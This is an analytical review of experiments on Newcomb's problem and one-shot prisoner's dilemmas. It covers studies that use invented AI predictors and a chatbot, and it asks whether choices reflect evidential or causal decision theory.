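Neither experiment tested directly for the rule of thumb by asking participants whether they thought their choice could affect the transfer. The answers might not have settled much, since someone who relies on an unspoken rule could sincerely deny believing this. Greene and colleagues also concede that the second story does not fully rule out backward causation, because the information the machine collects might include facts from the future, though they doubt that many participants read it that way.

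The four questions could have changed people's answers without making them think about causes. The questions present the two outcomes in which the machine errs just like the two in which it is right, even though the machine has never been wrong. A participant who concludes that all four are equally likely will value refusing the thousand at $500,000 and taking it at $501,000, so she will take it. A similar shortcut could explain the first experiment. Someone who has just worked out that one choice leads to $1 million and the other to $1,000 may simply pick the larger sum. Both participants would be responding to the outcomes the questions had put in front of them, and it would be a stretch to say that either was applying a decision theory.

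The article's manuscript also leaves some doubt about which questions participants saw. Of the four questions, it prints one twice, about taking the $1,000 when the machine had predicted a refusal, and omits another, about taking the $1,000 when the machine had predicted they would take it. This is probably a misprint, because the discussion refers to all four outcomes. If it isn't, participants worked out twice that taking the money could bring them $1,001,000 and never worked out that it could bring them only $1,000, which would have pushed them strongly towards two-boxing.

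Because the three changes were made together, the data can't show which of them affected the answers, or whether two of them worked only in combination. The stricter test may also have changed who stayed in the sample, although both experiments kept about 29% of their recruits. To separate the causes, researchers could randomly assign people to a story with or without the extra sentence and to two or four questions, and run all of these versions on both websites, for a total of eight groups. If the study lost participants at the same rate as these experiments, fifty usable answers per group would require about 1,400 recruits, which is feasible online.

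An AI agent could run into the same effect when it asks its principal what to do. Suppose the packaging firm's agent asks the owner about the $100 credit. It could write that forgoing the credit brings $10,000 if the software has forecast that she will forgo it, and that claiming it brings $100 if the software has forecast that she will claim it. Or it could add the cases where the software is wrong, in which forgoing the credit brings nothing and claiming it brings $10,100. Both messages are true. If the owner is like the participants in these experiments, she may well tell the agent to forgo the credit after reading the short message and to claim it after reading the long one. She could have worked out the extra information in the long message from the short one and a description of the scheme, so it isn't obvious that her second answer is more trustworthy.

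The reversal also affects an argument from popular opinion, which holds that taking one box reveals an evidential intuition, that a widely shared intuition is a reason to favour the theory that fits it, and that most people take one box. Greene and colleagues use their second experiment to deny that most people take one box. That conclusion seems too strong for 92 people and one version of the story, since one box was the more popular choice in every earlier poll and study in the table. The experiment is better used against the claim that a one-box answer reveals an evidential intuition. If two more comprehension questions are enough to make people like these answer differently, it's doubtful that the original answers expressed any settled intuition.

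A causal theorist might instead conclude from the earlier polls that most people choose wrongly. Greene and colleagues reply that one-boxers mostly misjudge the situation and then choose sensibly given what they assume. If refusing the thousand did cause the transfer, CDT would recommend refusing it. Dilip Ninan has argued that even a slight suspicion of such an influence is enough for CDT to recommend this. But Greene and colleagues' reply depends on the rule of thumb, and 31 people in the second experiment refused the thousand even after answering every question correctly. Some of them may still have been relying on the rule, but they are also the people in the sample most likely to have been reasoning as EDT recommends.

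### Whether two-boxers think like causal theorists

Greene and colleagues also tried to find out what sets two-boxers apart. One idea was that they care less about the past. Two-boxers stress that the machine has already made its prediction and nothing can change it now. Many people similarly prefer their own pains to be in the past and their pleasures in the future, which philosophers call future bias. The second story in the questionnaire tested for this bias with a pill that has either pleasant or painful effects. Participants said whether they would rather learn that they had taken it in the last six months or would take it in the next six.

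Future bias had no visible connection with the Newcomb choice. In the first experiment, 40% of two-boxers and 36% of one-boxers were future-biased. In the second, the small gap was reversed, with 38% of two-boxers and 42% of one-boxers future-biased. The first experiment had only 15 two-boxers, so it could have detected only a large difference, but the second had 61. Disregarding the past when choosing and caring less about past pleasures seem to be separate habits.

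The other idea was that two-boxers distinguish between how good it would be to learn that they had done something and what doing it causes. Greene and colleagues tested this by asking participants, after they had chosen, to imagine waking up with no memory of their choice and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made.

A textbook causal theorist who trusts the machine would take the thousand and then hope to learn that she had refused it, since that would mean she is almost certainly a millionaire. Greene and colleagues expected two-boxers to answer this way, but only 11 of the 76 two-boxers in their two experiments did. In the first experiment, 9 of the 15 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the thousand, and in the second, 56 of the 61 (92%) did.

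| Choice | Preferred to learn they took the thousand | Preferred to learn they refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Took the thousand, first experiment | 9 | 6 |
| Refused it, first experiment | 8 | 76 |
| Took the thousand, second experiment | 56 | 5 |
| Refused it, second experiment | 1 | 30 |

The textbook pattern was more common among two-boxers in the first experiment (40%) than in the second (8%), a gap that is hard to attribute to chance even with only 15 people in the first group. This may be because the first questionnaire led most people towards refusing, so those who took the money anyway were more likely to have thought about why. In the second, taking the money was the usual response, and people could choose it with much less thought.

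Greene and colleagues conclude that non-philosophers who two-box generally do not distinguish an option's value as news from its value as a choice, and that something else must lead them to take both boxes. Some participants may have wanted to hear that they had done what they considered sensible, whatever that implied about their winnings. The question about news also came straight after the choice, and people often like their answers to match. If either explanation is right, they weren't reporting news value in Joyce and Jeffrey's sense, and the result is weak evidence about whether they could draw the distinction if someone explained it.

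Alternatively, they may have answered with the money in mind. In the original problem, learning that you took the thousand is better news than learning that you refused it only if the machine's accuracy is below 50.05%. A participant who preferred that news because of the money must have thought the machine was hardly better than a coin toss at predicting her, despite its two million correct predictions. She may have thought that a machine in a story can't know her, or the questions about its errors may have made errors seem likely.

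On this reading, the two-boxers were not necessarily causal theorists. Someone who thinks the machine is only guessing should take the thousand under EDT too, and should be glad to learn that she took it, which is the combination that 56 of the 61 reported. The 66% who took the money in the second experiment may therefore include both people who accept the machine's record but think it irrelevant to their choice, and people who don't accept the record. Neither experiment asked participants how likely the machine was to be right about them, which would have helped to tell these groups apart.

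## Choices for real money when an AI is said to predict them

Between February 2025 and March 2026, two researchers gave 1,305 people from Prolific Newcomb-like choices and paid most of them according to what they chose. They also asked many participants how often they thought the predictor would be right, which Greene and colleagues had not done. About four in ten people took one box when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with fewer than two in ten when a random device had filled the box. But the participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy was too low for EDT to recommend taking one box with the sums on offer.

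There were four experiments, and the researchers registered their plans for each before collecting data.

| Experiment | Participants | One-boxing with an AI predictor | One-boxing in the comparison groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot picture, paid | 200 | 41% | 26% (random wheel) |
| Chatbot, paid | 601 | 45% without a chat, 42% with one | 15% (random generator) |
| Everyday stories, unpaid | 303 | 26.7% | 36.6% (human expert), 10.6% (no predictor) |
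| Five rounds, paid | 201 | 30.6% where the predictions kept failing | none |

### A certain dollar and an invented prediction

In the paid experiments, Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the predictor had predicted that the participant would open only Box B, and nothing otherwise. One-boxing paid $3 or nothing, and two-boxing paid $4 or $1. Participants also received $3 for about 15 minutes, so the choice affected a large part of their earnings. The researchers chose a small prize so that they could afford to pay it and the certain dollar would still be large enough to matter.

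In the robot experiment, half of the 200 participants saw a picture of a robot whose eyes followed their mouse cursor, and the other half saw a wheel that picked an outcome at random. Everyone moved the cursor over the picture, or clicked on it, until a progress bar filled, and then chose. Of the 100 people who saw the robot, 41 took one box, compared with 26 of the 100 who saw the wheel. With groups of this size, the true difference is plausibly between about 2 and 28 percentage points.

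The wheel is a useful control because a person's choice gives no evidence about where a random wheel stopped. If the wheel was equally likely to stop on either outcome, one-boxing was worth $1.50 on average and two-boxing $2.50, and CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes.

The AI didn't predict anything either. The researchers had programmed it to announce that everyone would one-box, so each one-boxer in the robot group received $3 and each two-boxer $4. Shafir and Tversky had also invented their predictor, but they gave participants a record for it. According to the instructions Neal quotes, 92% of people who chose only the opaque box had found the prize in it, against 17% of those who chose both. Participants in the new experiments weren't told how accurate the AI was, so each had to guess. Most people encounter predictive software this way, but it also means that two participants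 reading the same screen could have been facing different problems, if one trusted the AI and the other thought it no better than a coin toss.

The chatbot experiment tested whether contact with the AI makes people trust it more. Some participants chose right after the instructions. Others first had eight exchanges with a chatbot built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1, which asked about the last expensive thing they had bought, whether they believed in hard work or luck, and whether they would gamble the item on a coin toss. The researchers had told the chatbot to make people feel "Understood" and "Predicted", and to end by saying it knew what they would do next. For comparison, some participants in the random groups watched ten practice draws.

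The chat made no detectable difference. One-boxing was 42% after it and 45% without it, and 15% in the random groups with or without the practice draws. EDT would have given participants more reason to take one box if they had treated the chat as evidence that the AI knew them better. Perhaps the chat was unconvincing, or the words "AI" and "predict" had already had their full effect.

Participants had also read the rules before they met the chatbot. Someone who thought it was reading her intentions had a causal reason to seem like a one-boxer during the chat, just as some Gardner readers hoped to settle on one box while the predictor was still watching. That would not give her a causal reason to leave the dollar behind afterwards.

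### Choices that no belief in prediction explains

Between 15% and 26% of participants gave up a guaranteed dollar by taking only Box B when a random device had filled it. Some may have misunderstood the game despite passing a comprehension check, and others may have felt that taking both boxes was greedy or enjoyed the gamble. The same reasons presumably influenced some participants in the AI groups, so only one-boxing above this control rate can reasonably be attributed to a belief in prediction.

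The paper reports that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. Across the robot and chatbot experiments, 43% of people with an AI took one box, compared with about 18% of people with a random device. Given that 25-point difference, it is safer to say that the AI changed the choice of about a quarter of the participants. There is no way to tell which one-boxers they were.

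The floor fell from 26% in the robot experiment to 15% in the later chatbot experiment, a drop that chance would not often produce. One difference was that the wheel stayed on the screen while people chose in the robot experiment, but the researchers removed it from the chatbot experiment. We can only guess whether this mattered.

The researchers combined the two experiments and found that the odds of one-boxing (the number of one-boxers divided by the number of two-boxers) were 3.39 times as high with an AI as with a random device, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.45 to 4.70. The share of people taking one box was only about 2.4 times as high. The method they used assumes that both experiments measured an effect of the same size, but the odds ratio was about 2.0 in the robot experiment and 4.4 in the chatbot experiment. The AI clearly increased one-boxing in both, but 3.39 averages two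 effects that may well differ.

They also report that one-boxing cut earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%. Both figures come from the same average loss of 43 cents, since about 43% of people in the AI groups gave up a dollar. That loss is 10.7% of the $4 everyone could have had if the AI had always announced one-boxing, and 42.9% of the $1 they could have had if it had always announced two-boxing. This calculation holds the contents of Box B fixed, as a causal theorist would, which was correct here because the predictions were fake. With a genuine predictor that was right 80% of the time, one-boxers would have earned $2.40 on average and two-boxers $1.60.

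### Whether the one-boxers were following the evidence

By the formula given earlier, EDT favours taking one box with these payoffs only if the predictor's accuracy is above (3 + 1) / (2 × 3), or two thirds. With Newcomb's original sums, an accuracy just above half is enough.

After choosing, participants in the chatbot experiment imagined playing the game 100 times and estimated how often the predictor would match the choice they had made. Their mean estimate for the AI was about 62%. At that accuracy, one-boxing is worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 and two-boxing $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14. A participant with the average belief would therefore have taken both boxes under either EDT or CDT.

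On average, participants didn't believe in the AI's accuracy enough for EDT to recommend one box, which is a problem for the claim that the AI led them to reason evidentially. But the average doesn't rule the claim out, because it doesn't show how the estimates were spread. Suppose 40% of participants thought the AI was 80% accurate and the other 60% thought it was guessing. The mean would be 62%, and EDT would recommend one box to 40% of them, which is close to the share who took it. If nearly everyone had answered between 55% and 65%, EDT would have recommended one box to almost nobody. A better test would compare each participant's estimate with their own choice.

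Even that comparison would be incomplete, because participants gave an estimate only for the choice they had made, and the EDT calculation also requires the predictor's accuracy for the other choice. Let *a* be its accuracy for one-boxers and *b* its accuracy for two-boxers. One-boxing is worth 3a dollars and two-boxing is worth 1 + 3(1 − b), so EDT favours one-boxing when a + b is above 4/3. A one-boxer who put *a* at 62% could still be following EDT if she put *b* above about 71%. She might well do so if she thinks two-boxing is the obvious choice, which any predictor would expect.

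Another difficulty is that the researchers asked about the AI's prediction after participants had chosen. Someone who has just given up a dollar has a motive to say that the AI was probably right about her. The researchers also asked then which choice was more rational, with "not sure" as a third answer. Neither question can show what participants thought before choosing.

To get further, the researchers fitted four models to the choices in the chatbot experiment. In one, everyone chooses at random. A causal model has participants reason that one-boxing always costs them $1. An evidential model takes each participant's own estimate of accuracy, *p*, applies it to both choices, and makes one-boxing worth 6p − 4 dollars more than two-boxing. That figure is positive only when *p* is above two thirds. The last model is a mixture:

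P(one box) = q × σ(τ(6p − 4)) + (1 − q) × σ(−τ)

Here *q* is the probability that a participant reasons evidentially rather than causally, and τ is how strongly money affects the choice. The function σ turns a difference in value into a probability, so a participant usually picks the option that looks better to her. The researchers estimated *q* separately for the AI and random groups.

The mixture was best at predicting people left out of the fitting. It scored 713, where lower is better, against 716 for the purely evidential model, 729 for the causal one and 830 for random choice. The estimate of *q* was 0.68 with an AI and 0.44 with a random device, but the researchers accept that this difference isn't decisive, since the model gave only an 82.6% probability that *q* was higher with the AI. The plausible range for the random groups is unsurprisingly wide, from 0.08 to 0.84. A participant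 who thinks the device matches her half the time gets 6 × 0.5 − 4 = −1 under evidential reasoning, the same as under causal reasoning, so her choice doesn't show which kind she used.

A more serious reason to doubt the mixture is that simply assigning a one-boxing rate of 43.5% to the AI groups and 15% to the random groups, with no model of reasoning, would score about 670 on the same measure, far better than any of the four models. The participants' stated beliefs, combined with the two kinds of reasoning, therefore leave much of the AI's effect on their choices unexplained. The beliefs may be badly measured, or an AI may make one-boxing attractive in some way that is neither causal nor evidential. The ranking of the four models is good evidence that causal reasoning alone doesn't explain the choices, but much weaker evidence that evidential reasoning explains the rest.

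The threshold also limits what an AI agent could learn from choices like these. Suppose the owner of the packaging firm took both boxes in this game and thought that the predictor was 62% accurate. Her choice would be consistent with both EDT and CDT. If the seller's forecasting software were also 62% accurate, the two theories would recommend different choices in the packaging deal. Under EDT, her agent should forgo the $100 credit, because the expected value of forgoing it is $6,200 and that of claiming it is $3,900. Under CDT, it should claim the credit. An agent that claimed the credit because she took both boxes would be assuming that she follows CDT, and her choice in the game is not evidence of that.

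### Everyday stories and repeated failure

In a third experiment, 303 people read three short stories that resemble Newcomb's problem. In one, a company has already interviewed a job applicant and makes offers only to candidates it predicts will not interview elsewhere, and the applicant must decide whether to accept a rival's invitation. In another, a phone provider has chosen which customers get a discount by predicting who uses little data, and a customer is then offered free data. In the last, a platform has given priority to freelancers it predicted would apply only for a well-paid task, and a freelancer can apply for that task alone or for a badly paid one as well. All three stories explained that the decision was final. Each participant saw one story with an AI predictor, one with human experts and one with no predictor, and their choices did not affect their pay.

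Without a predictor, 10.6% of participants gave up the extra benefit, compared with 26.7% with an AI predictor and 36.6% with a human expert. So the effect does not depend on AI. People seem to have been at least as willing to defer to an experienced manager as to software, which weakens any explanation based on people being especially in awe of machines. The comparison between human and AI is imperfect because the freelancer story, as printed, mentions an AI system building psychological models of users even in the version with human administrators.

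The stories also gave people causal reasons that the boxes don't. A job applicant might decline the rival interview because he worries that the first company will hear about it, even if he has read that its decision is final. In the phone story, the provider predicts how much data the customer uses, not whether she will accept the offer, so accepting is at most a sign that she is a heavy user. An FDT agent would take the free data, since the prediction doesn't depend on how she makes this decision, while an EDT agent might decline it. Pooling the three stories mixes cases in which the theories recommend different choices.

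In the last experiment, 201 people played the box game for five rounds and saw the result after each one. The AI always predicted one-boxing for about half of them and two-boxing for the rest. Even when the predictions kept failing, the one-boxing rate was still 30.6%. The researchers see this as a sign that belief in the AI survives contrary evidence, though 30.6% is not far above the 26% who took one box against a random wheel.

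The odds of one-boxing fell by about a quarter per round in the group where the AI always predicted two boxes, but hardly changed in the group where it always predicted one box. People in the first group may have concluded that the AI was a poor predictor, but they could also have stopped taking only Box B because it was empty every time, without forming any view about prediction.

Repetition also brings back the concern with future predictions that Neal's conditions rule out. If a participant suspects that the AI learns from his past choices, it could be sensible to give up a dollar now to get more favorable predictions later.

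### Predictors that really predict

A real predictor would remove much of this uncertainty, and it wouldn't have to be very good. Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (*Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, 2015) recorded how participants moved the mouse while the task was being explained and while they were choosing. From these movements they predicted 73% of the decisions before people made them. If the accuracy were 73% for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, then even with prizes of $1 and $3, one-boxers would win $2.19 on average and two-boxers $1.81.

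Whether 73% accuracy is impressive depends on how evenly the participants were divided. If seven in ten had taken the same option, guessing that option for everyone would have been right 70% of the time. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose first reaction to Newcomb's problem was that surely almost everyone takes both boxes, so a predictor could be about 90% accurate by always predicting that. Such a predictor gives nobody a reason to take one box, because the opaque box is empty whatever they do. The invented AI in the robot experiment in effect predicted one-boxing for everyone. It was right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so *a* + *b* was exactly 1, well short of the 4/3 that EDT requires.

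A predictor has to fill the boxes before the participant deliberates, so it could use only the mouse movements made during the explanation. Tabatabaeian and colleagues found that response time was related to how closely a person's movements before the decision matched those during it, and they took this as a sign that people were showing their indecision through the mouse. If so, part of what a predictor needs may be visible early, though undecided people are presumably the hardest to predict.

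Shafir and Tversky had the data for a rough predictor but did not use one. Their participants had already answered dozens of questions about prisoner's dilemmas, and a simple rule based on those answers would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

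Neal also describes how to build a predictor that works. The experimenter sorts people into categories, by their earlier answers or by facts such as age, and finds out what share of each category takes one box. Always predicting each category's majority choice usually makes the predictor more accurate for one-boxers than for two-boxers, or the reverse, so it has to randomise some predictions to be equally accurate for both. In one of his examples, 80% of the population belongs to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belongs to a category in which 55% do. Predicting the majority choice is right for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If the predictor always predicts one-boxing for the smaller category and does so 14% of the time for the larger one, it is right 77% of the time for both groups.

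It is hard to find out how many people in each category take one box, because their choices may depend on how accurate they believe the predictor is. Neal argues that hypothetical questions aren't enough, since people often act differently when the situation is real. The experimenter would have to tell an early group, falsely, that the predictor already has a certain accuracy, see what they choose, and check whether those choices would make that accuracy achievable. If not, she would try again with a lower figure and new people. Only later participants would be told the truth about a working predictor.

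Larger stakes would help as well. Neal objects that Shafir and Tversky's participants were playing for about a dollar, so they may have cared about something other than the money and had little reason to think for long. Some people might likewise give up a certain dollar in Box A just to see whether an AI had guessed right. On a fixed budget, putting less in Box A would lower the accuracy a predictor needs, but it would also give people less reason to care about the choice. With 10 cents in Box A and $3 in Box B, 52% accuracy would be enough, but hardly anyone would mind losing the 10 cents.

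## One-shot prisoner's dilemmas against similar players

Many people cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and they do so more often when the other player seems similar to them. Under EDT this can be the right choice, because a similar player will probably choose the same way. But people might also cooperate out of kindness, or because they hope the other player will. The most informative evidence is an experiment by Shafir and Tversky, in which participants cooperated more often when they didn't know the other player's move than when they knew it, whichever move it was.

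### How similar the other player must be

Write T, R, P and S for the four payoffs a player can get. She gets T if she alone defects, R if both cooperate, P if both defect and S if she alone cooperates, and T > R > P > S. Let *s* be the probability, in her view, that the other player makes the same choice as she does. Under EDT the two options are worth

V(cooperate) = sR + (1 − s)S

V(defect) = sP + (1 − s)T

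Cooperating is worth more when s(R − P) > (1 − s)(T − S), which rearranges to

s > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

With the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 5 / (5 + 2), or 0.714. If *s* is 0.8, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.4 and defecting 1.8. If *s* is 0.6, the expected payoffs are 1.8 and 2.6. The threshold is always above one half because T − S is larger than R − P. It comes close to one half only when R is nearly as good as T and P nearly as bad as S, as in Lewis's version with the thousand and the million.

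Under CDT the other player's similarity makes no difference. If *q* is the probability that the other player cooperates, defecting raises the expected payoff by q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S), which is positive for every *q*. With T, R, P and S equal to 5, 3, 1 and 0, the advantage is 1 + q. A CDT agent therefore defects even if *s* is 1.

An EDT agent must estimate *s*. Suppose she treats every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Her own choice is then a sample of one, and by Laplace's rule of succession she should think there is a two-thirds chance that the other player will do the same. That is too low for the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, so she should defect. In a game that pays 85, 75, 30 and 25, where the threshold is 0.571, she should cooperate.

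If an EDT agent already knows that 40% of people like the other player cooperate, she learns almost nothing more about him from her own choice. The chance that he cooperates is about 40% whatever she does, so EDT and CDT both recommend defecting. An EDT agent who has read a lot about prisoner's dilemma experiments therefore has less reason to cooperate with a stranger than one who hasn't.

### Hofstadter's correspondents

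In 1983 Scientific American columnist Douglas Hofstadter ran the game by letter with twenty friends. The payoffs were $5, $3, $1 and $0. Each friend sent back a single choice, which counted against each of the other nineteen. Hofstadter thought that twenty rational people with the same problem should reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that is best if everyone chooses it. He called this "superrationality". Each friend would have earned $57 if all twenty had cooperated and $19 if all had defected.

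Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $43 (six times $5 and thirteen times $1), and each cooperator earned $15. Hofstadter's argument is closer to FDT than to EDT, because it relies on the players reasoning the same way, not just being alike. Most of his friends evidently didn't accept it, or didn't trust the others to accept it.

The fourteen defectors may still have used evidential reasoning. Under EDT, a friend who expected two in three of the others to choose as he did should also have defected, because the threshold for cooperating was 0.714. We also can't infer *s* from the results. Each cooperator matched 5 of the other 19 players and each defector matched 13, but these figures just reflect how the group split. Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone, in *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas* (2012), distinguish two correlations. Across pairs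 of players who choose independently, the correlation between their choices is zero. EDT instead uses the correlation in one player's expectations before she chooses, which can be positive because she doesn't yet know what sort of population she is in.

### Not knowing the other player's move

Shafir and Tversky's participants played a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each against a different opponent. *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks* explains that in some games they learned that a random draw had put them in a "bonus group", which let them see the opponent's move before choosing. They cooperated 3% of the time when they saw that the opponent had defected, 16% when they saw that he had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know his move.

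This is the *disjunction effect*, in which people who know only that one of two things has happened choose differently from how they would if they knew which. As Busemeyer and Pothos (2012) explain in *Social projection and a quantum approach for behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma*, an opponent whose move is unknown must still either cooperate or defect. If he cooperates with probability *q*, the cooperation rate against him should be q × 16% + (1 − q) × 3%, which is always between 3% and 16%. The observed rate was more than double the upper limit. Because the same participants played in all three conditions, we can also work out that in at least 18% of cases people cooperated without knowing the move but would have defected on learning either move.

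A CDT agent defects in all three conditions, so CDT can't explain the cooperation, and neither can a simple form of altruism. One of the games had payoffs of 85, 75, 30 and 25 points. Suppose a player values each of her opponent's points at *w* of her own. If he has cooperated, she loses 10 points by cooperating and he gains 50, so she cooperates when *w* is above 0.2. If he has defected, she loses 5 and he gains 55, so she cooperates when *w* is above 0.09. Altruists of this kind should therefore cooperate more often with known defectors than with known cooperators, but Shafir and Tversky found the reverse. When the opponent's move is unknown, the threshold for *w* is between 0.09 and 0.2, so the cooperation rate should lie between the other two.

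Expected reciprocity doesn't explain the results either, at least by itself. Someone who wants to cooperate with cooperators should be most willing to do so when she knows her opponent has cooperated, but participants cooperated less than half as often in that case as when they didn't know the opponent's choice. Reputation is an unlikely motive because each opponent was new. Some participants may have misunderstood the payoffs, but they cooperated only 3% of the time after a known defection, which suggests that pure error was rare.

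EDT does predict the pattern. Someone who doesn't know her opponent's move can treat her own as evidence about it, which favours cooperating if the opponent is similar enough. Once she has seen his move, her choice is no longer evidence of anything that matters to her, so she defects. The sure-thing principle says that if you would make the same choice in every case you think possible, you should make it without knowing which case holds. It doesn't apply to an EDT agent here, because her choice changes how likely she thinks each case is.

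In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky say that people who are uncertain often fail to consider each branch of a decision tree properly, and they link the cooperation to quasi-magical thinking. On their account, the participants would have defected if they had thought the problem through, whereas on the evidential account, thinking it through might have led them to cooperate. The three cooperation rates fit both accounts.

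### How often the effect appears

Several teams have repeated the experiment, with mixed results. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists seven prisoner's dilemma experiments with the same three conditions. The table shows its defection rates converted to cooperation rates, with Shafir and Tversky's first.

| Experiment | Opponent known to have defected | Opponent known to have cooperated | Move unknown |
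|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| 1 | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 23% | 37% |
| 3 | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| 4 | 17% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 17% | 27% | 30% |
| 6 | 23% | 17% | 20% |
| 7 | 13% | 27% | 23% |
| Average of 1 to 7 | 18% | 23% | 28% |

In four of the seven experiments, people cooperated most often when they didn't know the other player's move. In the other three, the cooperation rate for an unknown move was between the rates for known cooperation and known defection, as the law of total probability requires. On average, the rate was only about 5 percentage points higher when the move was unknown than when people knew the other player had cooperated, compared with 21 points in Shafir and Tversky's data.

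Even the four positive results may be fragile. Every rate in the list is a rounded multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests groups of about 30 people. If so, the gaps between an unknown move and a known cooperator in those four experiments are two, four, three and one people. The effect is probably real, since most of the data point the same way, but Shafir and Tversky's figures look like high estimates of its size.

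In all seven experiments, people also cooperated more often after a known defection than Shafir and Tversky's participants did. Between 10% and 27% of choices after a known defection were cooperative. Evidential reasoning can't explain cooperating with a known defector, so these choices came from something else, such as kindness, confusion or a wish to do what the experimenter seemed to want.

### Explanations that don't involve evidence about the other player

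*Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* contrasts Shafir and Tversky's explanation, "reluctance to think", with a rival called "equate-to-differentiate". According to the rival, a player who doesn't know the other's move pays less attention to the differences between her own payoffs and more to the differences between his. In the 85, 75, 30, 25 game, her choice changes her own payoff by only 5 or 10 points but changes his by 50 or 55, so she might naturally treat her own loss as negligible and cooperate. This is a more complicated concern for others, because it depends on which payoffs she is paying attention to. The explanation still lacks a reason why knowing his move would return her attention to her own 5 or 10 points.

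Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues (2019), in *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games*, give a fuller mechanism. They assume that people care only about their own payoffs but can't weigh every possibility, so people choose by imagining one or a few outcomes. The player treats each option as a gamble, where cooperating yields 75 or 25 and defecting yields 85 or 30. With no information about her opponent, she gives each of his moves a probability of one half. She then imagines a single comparison between the two gambles, and larger differences are more likely to come to mind.

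There are four comparisons she could imagine.

| Imagined result of cooperating | Imagined result of defecting | She then |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 85 | defects |
| 75 | 30 | cooperates |
| 25 | 85 | defects |
| 25 | 30 | defects |

Only the comparison of 75 with 30 leads her to cooperate. Because the difference is large, this comparison comes to mind more often than one time in four. The model's formulas give it a probability of about 37% in this game, which matches the cooperation rate Shafir and Tversky found when the opponent's move was unknown. The comparison can't arise if she knows his move, because he cooperates in one of the two outcomes and defects in the other. The model then predicts that she almost never cooperates, which fits the 3% cooperation rate after a known defection but not the 16% after a known cooperation.

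The model also predicts that cooperation should decline with mental capacity and with time spent thinking, because a player who imagines more outcomes gets closer to the true expected values, which favour defecting. Nobandegani and colleagues cite an experiment by Kanazawa and Fontaine in which more intelligent people defected more, and a review by Rand in which deliberation also increased defection. Across eleven games in which only P varied, the model's predictions account for 98% of the variation in how often people cooperated. That figure measures how well the model tracks changes from game to game, but its predicted rates all stayed below about 30%, while people cooperated between about 20% and 70% of the time.

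Cooper and colleagues (1996) wrote that "If players are egoists, cooperation will not be observed" in one-shot games. Nobandegani and colleagues offer their result as a refutation, but the refutation depends on a questionable step. The player imagines the opponent's move separately for each of her options, as though he could cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. If she imagined one move and held it fixed, defecting would win every time, however few outcomes she considered. She cooperates only when she compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, which is also the comparison an EDT agent makes when *s* is 1. So the model may describe a crude and unintended version of evidential reasoning more than an alternative to it. Unlike EDT, the model does not include similarity, so a player should cooperate no more often with her own twin than with a stranger, unless she estimates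 a different chance that the twin will cooperate.

Busemeyer and Pothos prefer to change the probability theory. They borrow the mathematics of quantum physics, but don't suggest that brains are quantum computers. In their model, a player who doesn't know the other's move starts in an undecided state that is not a mixture of "he cooperated" and "he defected", so the law of total probability need not apply to her. As she thinks, the payoffs push her towards defecting, while a second process, which they identify with social projection, brings her belief about the other's move into line with her own intended move. The model can therefore reproduce the disjunction effect, but ordinary probability can accommodate it too if we accept that people reason differently when they don't know the other's move. For our purposes, the model adds the possibility that payoffs and projection act at the same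 time in the same person.

### Social projection

In *Why cooperate?*, Krueger and Acevedo (2003) proposed that social projection, expecting others to choose as one does oneself, is the mechanism behind cooperation in one-shot dilemmas. In *Perceptions of Self and Other*, they found that players who projected their own attitudes onto others were more likely to cooperate, independently of any concern for reputation or self-image. Cooperators did seem more moral than defectors, both to other people and to themselves. Players whose opponents defected seemed less competent, especially if they themselves had cooperated.

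A correlation between projecting and cooperating could arise in two ways. One player might cooperate because she thinks that if she does, the other player probably will too. Another might cooperate because she is generous, and then assume that most people are like her. Only the first kind of player is reasoning evidentially. An experimenter who asks about expectations after the choice can't tell the two apart, and the paid games against an AI predictor had the same problem.

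Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone therefore stress expectations that people hold before choosing. A player can estimate how likely the other is to cooperate on the supposition that she cooperates herself, and again on the supposition that she defects. Call the first estimate *a*, and let *b* be the probability that he defects if she does. She should then cooperate under EDT when

aR + (1 − a)S > bP + (1 − b)T

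Suppose she thinks he would cooperate 70% of the time if she does and 40% of the time if she doesn't, so that *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.6. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, cooperating is worth 2.1 and defecting 2.6. In the 85, 75, 30, 25 game, cooperating is worth 60 and defecting 52. The same projection supports defecting in the first game and cooperating in the second, so we can't tell whether EDT would have a person cooperate just from evidence that she projects.

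Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone ran three studies in which, as Busemeyer and Pothos summarise them, participants recommended a move to an imaginary player in variations on the game and judged how rational and how moral the player was. Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone report that the data "uniquely support the projection hypothesis" over theories based on morality, reciprocity, concern for others, team loyalty or error, and Busemeyer and Pothos found the case convincing. But advisers don't bear the consequences of the move they recommend, so they may recommend one they would not make with their own money.

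Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone also compare Newcomb's problem to a trust game with the order of moves reversed. In an ordinary trust game, a person may honour trust because someone took a risk on him. The one-boxer trusts that the predictor has filled the box, but the predictor has already acted and can't respond to that trust. They conclude that trusting a predictor should be harder than trusting a person, although the evidence works the same way in both cases. Acevedo and Krueger had earlier found signs of evidential reasoning when people dealt with other people, but not with something non-human. The later experiments with an AI predictor make it doubtful that the limit is that strict, though in the everyday stories people gave up the extra benefit more often for a human expert than for an AI.

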